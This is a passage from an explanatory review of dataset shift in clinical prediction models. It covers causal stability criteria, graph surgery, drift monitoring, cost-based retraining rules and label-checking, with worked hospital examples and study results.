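Colliders are the least intuitive case. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that admits patients for either severe asthma or heart failure, which makes admission a collider because both conditions lead to it. Suppose each condition affects 10% of people, the two are unrelated, and the hospital admits everyone with at least one of them. Among admitted patients, 10% of those with asthma have heart failure, compared with all of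 those without asthma. A model trained on these records would associate asthma with a lower risk of heart failure, and this association would differ at a hospital with a different admission policy.

### The stability criterion

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, call a prediction stable if the probability of the outcome given the chosen inputs is the same in every setting the graph allows. Their criterion has two conditions:

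1. No active path from the inputs to the outcome uses a changeable mechanism.
2. The outcome's own mechanism is fixed.

In the test-ordering example, a prediction from age alone is stable. Adding the test order as an input makes it unstable, because the arrow from disease to order is part of a policy that can change. Using the test result without the order doesn't help, since a blank result shows that nobody ordered the test.

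The criterion can wrongly classify a prediction as stable because it covers only paths that start at an input. Suppose every patient takes a blood test and the model uses only the result. The disease affects 5% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, and the share of older patients grows from 20% to 80%. Prevalence then rises from 12% to 33%, so the same result implies a higher risk. But the only path from the result to the disease is a single fixed arrow, so the prediction still meets the criterion for stability.

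Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use a safer check, which requires the outcome to be independent of every square once the inputs are known. The squares mark the mechanisms that may change. Here, the path from the square through age to disease is active unless the model uses age as an input.

Stability rules out concept shift for the chosen inputs, but a covariate shift can still raise the error of a stable prediction, as it did for model 2 when group B grew. A shift can also make an unstable prediction more accurate.

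### One model under three ordering policies

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients of the same age, and 200 of them have the disease. Doctors order the test for 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Among those tested, 50% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones test positive.

Of the 240 tested patients, 160 are ill. Even among those with a negative result, 80 out of 152 are ill, because the doctors tested people they had good reason to think were ill. A model trained on these data therefore predicts disease for everyone who takes the test and nobody else. It misclassifies 40 ill patients who were not tested and 80 healthy patients who were, for an error rate of 12%.

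At a hospital that tests widely, doctors order the test for 80% of ill patients and 60% of healthy ones. The same model is wrong about 520 patients there, or 52%. At a more selective hospital, where doctors test 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, the model's error rate falls to 6%. The same mechanism, doctors' choice of whom to test, has changed in both places, but only the first change is harmful.

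The original hospital can calculate the 52% error in advance. It weights each labeled case by the probability of its order status given age and disease under the new policy, divided by the same probability under the old one. Tested healthy patients get a weight of 60/10 = 6, so their contribution to the error grows from 8% to 48%, while untested ill patients still contribute 4%. This is importance weighting applied to a single mechanism. Thams and colleagues search for the most damaging policy within limits the user sets. Without limits, the worst policy is one no hospital would adopt, in which every healthy patient is tested and no ill ones are.

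Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) checked a forecast of this kind against real data in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. They studied a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at two hospitals with similar patients. Doctors ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients at one hospital and 23% at the other.

In a sample of 10,000 patients from the first hospital, the researchers looked for the subset of each size on which the model should do worst, keeping the mix of demographics and disease fixed. In the worst 39% of the sample, 23% of patients had been tested. The model's estimated accuracy on this subset roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. The researchers also estimated that the model would do worse where doctors test widely instead of selectively, but that doubling the testing rate would do little harm.

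This is encouraging evidence that operators can anticipate harm, but it comes from one pair of hospitals in the same network. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here, because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis. A model that never predicted it would be right about 98% of the time.

### What to monitor for each change

The graph also helps the hospital decide what to watch. For a model that uses age, order and result:

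| What changes | Does the learned relation still hold? | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Mix of ages** | Yes, but the error rises if ages the model handles badly become more common | Share of patients in each age group, combined with the source error for that group |
| **Ordering policy** | No | Testing rate and share of positive results |
| **How the disease affects the result, for example after an equipment change** | No | The same samples measured on old and new equipment |
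| **How the disease arises** | No, whichever inputs the model uses | True outcomes |

The testing rate alone isn't enough to detect a harmful shift. If doctors tested 240 out of 1,000 patients at random, the testing rate would stay at 24%, but the model's error would rise from 12% to 34%. The change would show up in the share of positive results, which would fall from 37% to 18%.

Knowing the cause also helps in choosing a remedy. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the monitoring equipment gives different readings than the first hospital's would for the same patient. Importance weighting hardly helps, because the relation between the readings and sepsis has changed. The hospital needs to calibrate the equipment instead.

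### Dropping inputs, graph surgery and adjustment

The simplest response is to drop the vulnerable inputs, which here are the test order and the test result. This leaves only age, which is the same for all 1,000 patients, so the model predicts "healthy" for everyone and has a 20% error at all three hospitals. Thams and colleagues consider dropping every test-related input too conservative when the ordering policy can change only moderately.

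Graph surgery keeps more information. Subbaswamy and colleagues developed it to predict as if the changeable mechanism didn't exist. They delete the arrows into the variable and remove its mechanism from the formula. An ordinary model in effect calculates

P(disease | age, order, result) ∝ P(disease | age) × P(order | age, disease) × P(result | disease, order),

where ∝ means that the probabilities of disease and no disease still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Surgery removes the middle factor:

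surgery prediction ∝ P(disease | age) × P(result | disease, order).

For a positive result, this gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for disease and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for no disease, so the chance of disease is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56%. The chance is 12% after a negative result and 20% without a test, so the model predicts disease only for patients who test positive.

| Model | Error at original hospital | Error with wide testing | Error with selective testing |
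|---|---|---|---|
| **All inputs** | 12% | 52% | 6% |
| **Order and result dropped** | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Graph surgery** | 12.8% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Surgery raises error by 0.8 points at the original hospital and avoids 35 points of error at the one that tests widely. It keeps the prediction formula the same across hospitals, but its error still varies. Its probabilities can also be badly calibrated. At the original hospital, it gives patients with a positive result a 56% chance of being ill, when 91% of them are.

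Another response is to adjust an input. In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) consider a model that uses low blood pressure to detect meningitis. Beta blockers also lower blood pressure, and doctors often prescribe them to smokers, who have a higher risk of meningitis. If the records omit smoking and the prescribing policy changes, the drug is a vulnerable input. Dropping the drug from the model makes blood pressure vulnerable too, because a low reading may then be a sign of the drug.

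Subbaswamy and Saria instead estimate what the patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug. If the drug lowers it by 10 mmHg, they add 10 to the reading. This adjustment can remove a single arrow, while surgery removes every arrow into a variable. However, it requires an accurate estimate of the drug's effect and assumes that the effects of different causes add up.

### What stability gained and what it cost

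The table compares ordinary models with stable ones in three experiments. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is more sensitive to false alarms than AUROC when a disease is rare.

| Experiment | Ordinary model, source and target | Stable model, source and target |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated hospitals, adjusted input (AUROC, higher is better)** | 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.96 and 0.97 |
| **Sepsis records, adjusted input (AUPRC, higher is better)** | 0.45 and 0.24 | 0.38 and 0.30 |
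| **Bicycle rentals, dropped inputs (squared error, lower is better)** | 37 and 51 | 41 and 58 |

The ordinary model in the simulation was a logistic regression, which couldn't represent how a treatment's effect wears off over time. The adjustment accounted for this, which may be why stability appeared not to reduce performance. A fairer comparison is a model given both the adjusted and the vulnerable inputs, which scored 0.97 at the source hospital and 0.92 at the target.

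The sepsis results show a clearer trade-off. Subbaswamy and Saria created the shift by removing most of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data. The stable model did worse than the other model on similarly selected patients but better on the full population. Both models scored lower on the full population, probably partly because sepsis was less common there (1.4% rather than 2%) and AUPRC tends to fall when positive cases are rarer.

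On the bicycle data, where each season served in turn as the source, the stable model was worse on average than the ordinary model, even in the other seasons. But its target errors varied less, spanning a range of 35 compared with 105 for the ordinary model. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that stability is more valuable when large shifts are likely or the worst case matters most.

Graph surgery did less well on the same data. In eight tests, each on a different combination of season and year, it had the lowest error of four methods three times. But its average error was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression, and its worst was 54.8, compared with 47.7. The graph was only a hypothesis about how weather and rentals are related, so it may have been wrong, or the shifts may have been too small to justify surgery. Either way, these results don't show that surgery protects against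 the worst case in practice.

### When the disease causes the measurement

Sometimes the right response to a vulnerable relation is to add an input. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) studied models that diagnose a disease from something it causes, such as an abnormal heart recording (ECG). Many such models leave out age and body mass index, even when these affect both the disease and the recording.

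If the age mix changes but the effects of age don't, predictions from the recording alone are unstable, and adding age as an input makes them stable. In one simulation, a trait standing in for age was present in 40% of source cases. When it was present in more than 80% of target cases, the model that ignored it did worse than guessing, while the model that used it still performed as well as possible.

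The advice can reverse when the trait doesn't cause the disease. If the two are related only through some other factor and that relation changes, adding the trait can make predictions worse. An analyst therefore has to know why age and disease are related.

The benefit was small on real data. Blaas and colleagues trained a model on a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings, then raised the share of test patients over 74 from 25% to 90%. Adding age helped slightly for some diagnoses and did not lower AUROC. They also checked that the frequency of each diagnosis within each age group stayed about the same, as the theory requires. This was almost certain because they created the shift by resampling patients by age. A real hospital would need outcomes from the new site to check this.

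Butler and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a four-stage design process. Doctors and engineers first choose what to predict and where the model will operate. They then draw the graph with its changeable mechanisms, check whether enough stable information remains, and choose how to deploy the model.

In one example, Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts severe dementia within two years. If a clinic prescribes the drug donepezil only in advanced cases, a model trained there treats a prescription as a sign that severe dementia is near. At a clinic that prescribes it early, the model overestimates the risk. The researchers suggest removing the drug from the model's inputs and relying on a biomarker, unless a stress test shows that the shift does little damage or data from the new clinic allow reweighting. Their framework is a guide to reasoning about such shifts, and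 they don't test whether teams that follow it build better models.

### What if the graph is wrong or incomplete?

Even graph surgery can fail if the graph omits a variable, such as the severity of an illness. Suppose doctors order the test mainly for severe cases, which are also more likely to test positive. If another hospital tests milder cases too, the share of tested ill patients who test positive will fall, although the graph treats this share as fixed.

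Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, but argue that even basic information about the direction of cause and effect is useful. *I-SPEC* (2020) partly addresses this problem by learning part of the graph, and which mechanisms shifted, from several datasets, but it can't reveal a shift that none of those datasets contains. An analyst can also repeat the analysis with every plausible graph and trust only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

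Shifts that nobody lists are a problem even when the causal diagram is correct. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case estimate gives false confidence if it leaves out important real-world changes. Butler and colleagues' grouping of the sources of shift could serve as a checklist. It covers changes in the patients, changes in how hospitals select, treat and measure them, and changes in definitions, such as the revised criteria for sepsis. No checklist is complete, so the hospital still needs to check some true outcomes.

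A model can also estimate a stable relation poorly when it has little relevant data. In the test-ordering example, the original hospital tested only 80 healthy patients, and eight had a positive result. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 5% to 19%. An estimate of 19% would lower the surgery model's prediction after a positive result from 56% to about 40%, so the model would never predict disease. More records from the same hospital would narrow the range of plausible rates.

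If the outcome's own mechanism changes, no set of inputs gives a stable prediction. Graph surgery can still use the outcome's effects by removing P(disease | age) from the formula as well. When Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated such a change, the surgery model's error stayed roughly constant, while ordinary regression's error grew quickly as conditions moved away from those in training. But in the test-ordering example, the only information left is that a positive result is five times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one. To turn that into a probability, the hospital needs to know how common the disease is now. A positive result means a 56% chance of disease if 20% of patients have it, but only about 9% if 2% do.

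## How should tolerance and label checks be set, and what should follow an alarm?

A hospital can't list every change that might harm its model, so it has to decide in advance how large a rise in error justifies action, how many outcomes to check, and what to do if the check confirms harm. These decisions depend on the consequences of each choice and on how often harmful shifts occur, which a drift test doesn't measure.

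### Setting the tolerance from costs

Acting on a rise in error makes sense when the mistakes it would prevent cost more than the action itself. The break-even point is

tolerance = cost of acting / (cost of one mistake × predictions until the next planned update).

Suppose it costs $30,000 to retrain and revalidate a model, and each mistake costs $200. If the model makes 100 predictions a day and the next planned update is 30 days away, the tolerance is a rise in the error rate of 30,000 / (200 × 3,000), or five percentage points. If retraining would remove only half of the rise, the tolerance doubles to ten points. Cheaper responses have lower tolerances, so a hospital might check some outcomes after a small suspected rise but retrain only after a large one.

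In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) show that a retraining rule that ignores costs can retrain too rarely or too often. On Australian electricity price data, the best possible schedule retrained 5.6 times on average when retraining cost as much as getting 10% of one period's predictions wrong, and never when it cost as much as getting 90% wrong. The drift detector ADWIN retrained about once in both cases, because cost isn't one of its inputs. The researchers' own method, which forecasts the errors of current and future models, had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets.

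The hospital often has to act before it knows whether a shift is harmful. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, gives a rule for this: retrain when

probability of a harmful shift > cost of retraining / cost of leaving the model alone.

If a harmful shift would raise the error by ten points, leaving the model alone for 30 days would cost 0.10 × 3,000 × $200 = $60,000. The hospital should retrain if the probability that the shift is harmful is above 50%. This assumes that retraining removes the whole increase in error if the shift is harmful, and costs the same either way. Katz recommends halving and doubling each cost to see whether the decision changes. In the first example, a cost of $100 per mistake would raise the tolerance to ten points and $400 would lower it to 2.5, so the hospital would need a better estimate of that cost.

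### Small groups need their own limits

If a group makes up 5% of patients, its error could rise from 10% to 100% and add only 4.5 points to the overall error, which is within the five-point tolerance.

The group has only 150 patients in 30 days, so applying the cost formula to it alone gives a break-even rise of 30,000 / (200 × 150), or 100 percentage points, and retraining would never be worthwhile. The hospital should instead set a limit on the error that any patient in the group may face. It can also choose a cheaper response than retraining, such as not using the model for that group.

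### Most alarms can be false when harm is rare

The error monitor that Darabi and colleagues tested on radio signals raised an alarm in 82% of harmful time windows and 9% of benign ones. If a hospital's monitor had the same rates and 5% of its windows were harmful, then out of 1,000 windows, the 50 harmful ones would cause 41 alarms and the 950 benign ones would cause about 86, so only about one alarm in three would be correct.

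| Share of windows that are harmful | Share of alarms that are correct | Share of windows without an alarm that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 8% | 0.2% |
| **5%** | 32% | 1% |
| **20%** | 69% | 5% |
| **50%** | 90% | 17% |

Such a monitor can still be worth having. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026), a study of industrial machines, gives a simple cost formula. For each harmful window,

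cost = κ × (false alarms per harmful window) + share of harmful windows missed,

where κ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed harmful window. With 5% of windows harmful, the error monitor costs 1.71κ + 0.18, and having no monitor costs 1. The monitor therefore pays off if a false alarm costs less than about half as much as a missed window. The input drift detector in the same radio study, which flagged benign windows almost as often as harmful ones, pays off only if a false alarm costs less than about a fifteenth as much. (The formula leaves out the cost of responding to correct alarms.)

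A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays the correct ones. When *KAISEN* (2026), a study of auditing tools for clinical risk models, raised the threshold from four to eight standard deviations, the average time between false alarms rose from 10 windows to 52. But the monitor detected 38 of 48 simulated shifts instead of 41, and the average detection delay grew from about 1,800 patients to 3,400.

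Suppose each false alarm leads to a $5,000 check and a harmful shift raises the error rate by five percentage points. Over 52 windows, the higher threshold avoids about four checks, saving $20,000. But for each harmful shift, it delays the alarm by another 1,600 patients, which adds 80 mistakes at a total cost of $16,000. The higher threshold is therefore cheaper only if at most about one harmful shift occurs in 52 windows, and any shifts it misses would add to its cost.

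### How many labels a check needs

After an alarm, the hospital can check the outcomes of a random sample of recent patients. If the normal error is p₀ and the hospital wants to detect a rise to p₁, the number of labels it needs is about

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))².

The constants give a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

| Normal error | Error to detect | Labels needed |
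|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 12% | 1,470 |
| **10%** | 15% | 250 |
| **10%** | 20% | 70 |
| **2%** | 3% | 1,400 |
| **15%** | 20% | 340 |

With 250 labels, the check is positive if the error in the sample is above about 13.1%. A positive result is evidence that the error has risen above 10%, but not that it has risen by more than a five-point tolerance. If the true error were 13%, a benign rise, the check would be positive almost half the time. To show that the error is above 15%, the hospital has to use 15% as p₀, as in the last row.

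The check should also account for the base rate. Suppose benign windows have 10% error and harmful ones 15%, and an alarm has a 32% chance of being correct. A positive check raises that chance to about 88%, but a negative check lowers it only to about 9%, because a test with 80% power misses one harmful shift in five. That is still higher than the 5% chance of a harmful shift before the alarm. Raising the power to 90% takes about 360 labels and lowers the chance after a negative check to about 5%.

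Checking labels first is usually cheaper than retraining after every alarm. Suppose one of three alarms is correct, and it reflects a harmful rise of ten points. Ignoring all three alarms costs $60,000 in mistakes, and retraining after each costs $90,000. Checking 250 patients after each alarm, at $20 a label, costs $15,000 in all, and retraining once after the correct alarm brings the total to $45,000. This total excludes the cost of wrong check results and of mistakes made while waiting.

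At 100 patients a day, the hospital would need 50 days to collect 250 labels for a group that makes up 5% of patients, even if it labeled everyone in the group. It may have to settle for detecting only a large rise in error. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 70 labels, or two weeks.

### Routine checks, and who gets a label

The hospital also needs checks when there is no alarm. The monitor in the example misses nine of the 50 harmful windows, and no label-free monitor can detect a pure concept shift. Checking labels for 250 patients a month would cover about 8% of patients. It is better to feed these labels into one of the sequential tests described earlier than to run a separate 5% test every month. Few medical products seem to come with such a plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9%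 of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Both kinds of check give wrong results if the labeled patients differ from the rest. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) reports simulations in which a model caught 75% of positive cases. Among labeled patients, it seemed to catch only 63% when difficult cases were more likely to have a label, and 85% when easy cases were.

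A useful model can create this bias itself. Corbin and colleagues studied models that predict blood test results and recommend skipping a test when the result is nearly certain. If doctors follow the recommendation, the hospital never gets the results the model predicted with the most confidence. In the study's simulation, the AUROC on the remaining tests was up to 20% too low, which could lead a hospital to withdraw a model that works well.

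Their remedy is to withhold a random 5% of the alerts and give each of those cases a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. Suppose the model issues alerts for 800 of 1,000 tests and is wrong about 2% of them, but is uncertain about the other 200 and wrong about 30% of those. Its true error is 7.6%. If doctors follow every alert, the hospital sees only the 200 uncertain cases and measures an error of 30%. Withholding 40 alerts gives the right answer on average, but the estimate is noisy because each mistake among those 40 cases adds two percentage points.

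Withholding advice about an unnecessary blood test does little harm, but withholding a sepsis warning could kill someone, so the hospital needs another source of labels for warnings like that. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and warns that these labels can be wrong too. If 5% of them were wrong at random, a two-class model with a true error of 10% would appear to have an error of 14%. The hospital should therefore measure its baseline error with the same kind of label.

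### Estimating the effect of each data problem

An alarm may come from a fault in the hospital's software rather than a change in its patients, and retraining is the wrong response to a broken database link. In October 2026, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to estimate how much each fault matters without current labels:

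1. Take past cases with known outcomes as a reference.
2. Find out which data-processing steps have changed, using records such as whether a link between two tables succeeded or how old a stored value is.
3. Reproduce those faults in the reference cases. If a value is now missing for 60% of patients, delete it for 60% of the reference cases and fill the gaps the way the live system does.
4. Reweight the reference cases to match today's patients, using only features that the faults haven't affected.
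5. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. The result is an estimate of its current performance.
6. Repeat the test with one fault left out. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

Suppose the model's error was originally 10%, and the test gives 18% with the fault and 12% without it. Repairing the fault would lower the error by six points. The remaining two-point increase comes from the change in patients and is within the tolerance.

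Treating a fault as a change in the population can give a worse estimate of a model's performance than assuming nothing has changed. In one experiment, a model predicted which subscribers would leave a music service. When less active users really became more common, ordinary importance weighting estimated the F1 score to within 0.01. When a fault instead set half of the users' activity to zero, importance weighting was off by 0.16, while assuming no change was off by 0.09. The fault had changed the relation between recorded activity and leaving, because an active user with a false zero is less likely to leave than a truly inactive one.

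Leest and colleagues then added simulated faults to real datasets whose populations also differed. The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

| | Twelve benchmark datasets | Music subscriptions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assume no change** | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| **Importance weighting on all inputs** | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
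| **Reproduce faults and reweight** | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The combined method was best in most comparisons, but assuming no change did slightly better for the F1 score on the loan data. An average error of three points is also too large to settle a borderline case when the tolerance is five.

The estimates of repair gains may be more useful in practice. In a 12-week simulation with the music data, labels arrived after 37 days and five faults developed. In week 6, a link to user profiles was failing for many users, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting a change in how the system recorded payment methods would have gained the most. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

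The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. The cause is unknown, but reweighting can't reproduce a concept shift. The main experiments assume that the operator has correctly identified every fault. When four faults occurred together, the estimates got worse as the operator identified fewer of them. Nobody has yet tested the method on real incidents in a working system.

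### When updating the model makes it worse

Even after a correct alarm, an update pays off only if the shift lasts long enough. A simplified version of a rule from Darabi and colleagues is

minimum duration = time to prepare the update + cost of the update / daily saving.

If retraining takes 30 days and costs $30,000, and the new model would save $2,000 a day, the shift has to last 45 days for retraining to break even. A six-week flu season would end before then, so the hospital would do better to ask doctors to rely less on the model for a while.

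Updates can also fail. When Darabi and colleagues adapted their radio model without labels, its error after 200 training steps was 1.2 to 5.4 times as high as before. A check on fresh data rejected 91 of 147 attempted updates. Most of the reduction in squared error came from switching to a conventional method.

In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested models that learned continuously from simulated data and restarted from scratch after every alarm. Restarting clearly helped when the correct labels flipped. When the change was mild, streams with a correct alarm had higher error than those where the model kept learning. More false alarms correlated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with lower error in two. High error may have caused some of the false alarms, because a model that makes many mistakes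 can set off detectors that monitor its errors. Restarting from scratch is also more drastic than most retraining.

Guan and colleagues warn that a medical model updated on recent patients' data can become less accurate on rare diseases or small patient groups. Mixing older cases into the training data reduces this risk. Before replacing the old model, the hospital should compare it with the updated one on recent labeled cases that it didn't use for training, overall and in each important group.

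### Evidence from the Toronto hospitals

Subasri and colleagues provide some of the most relevant clinical evidence. They trained their mortality model on records from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on 2019 and 2020. Their detector applied the MMD to the model's predictions, so it needed no outcomes. They also compared hospitals, age groups and periods before and after changes in laboratory testing. Several of the shifts they detected harmed particular groups of patients:

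| Change | Patients | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of BNP tests** | Mental and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 |
| **Number of D-dimer tests** | Digestive diseases | −0.16 |
| **Number of D-dimer tests** | Cancers and other tumors | −0.11 |
| **Move from community to academic hospitals** | Aged 65 or older | −0.05 |

The study's uncertainties come from training the model five times, so they probably understate how much a small group's result could vary by chance.

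The researchers then simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating the model with data from recent patients when the detector found a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings used 1,000 encounters for each drift test, a p-value threshold of 0.01 and data from the previous 60 days. Longer training made the model overfit and forget what it had learned earlier.

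During the COVID-19 pandemic, the updated model also did better than one left unchanged. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 (p = 0.007), which is hard to believe because AUROC can't exceed 1. The unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, but it scored 0.75 to 0.87 for the diagnostic groups reported from the same test years. That updating helped is more credible than the reported size of the gain. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months they used for evaluation, which would make updating look better than it would in a new period.

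An update can help one hospital and harm another. Training on all seven hospitals raised the average AUROC by 0.04 for both academic and community hospitals, but as more community data was added during fine-tuning, the model got steadily worse at academic hospitals. The evaluation used only past records, so it can't show whether acting on the alarms would have changed anyone's treatment.
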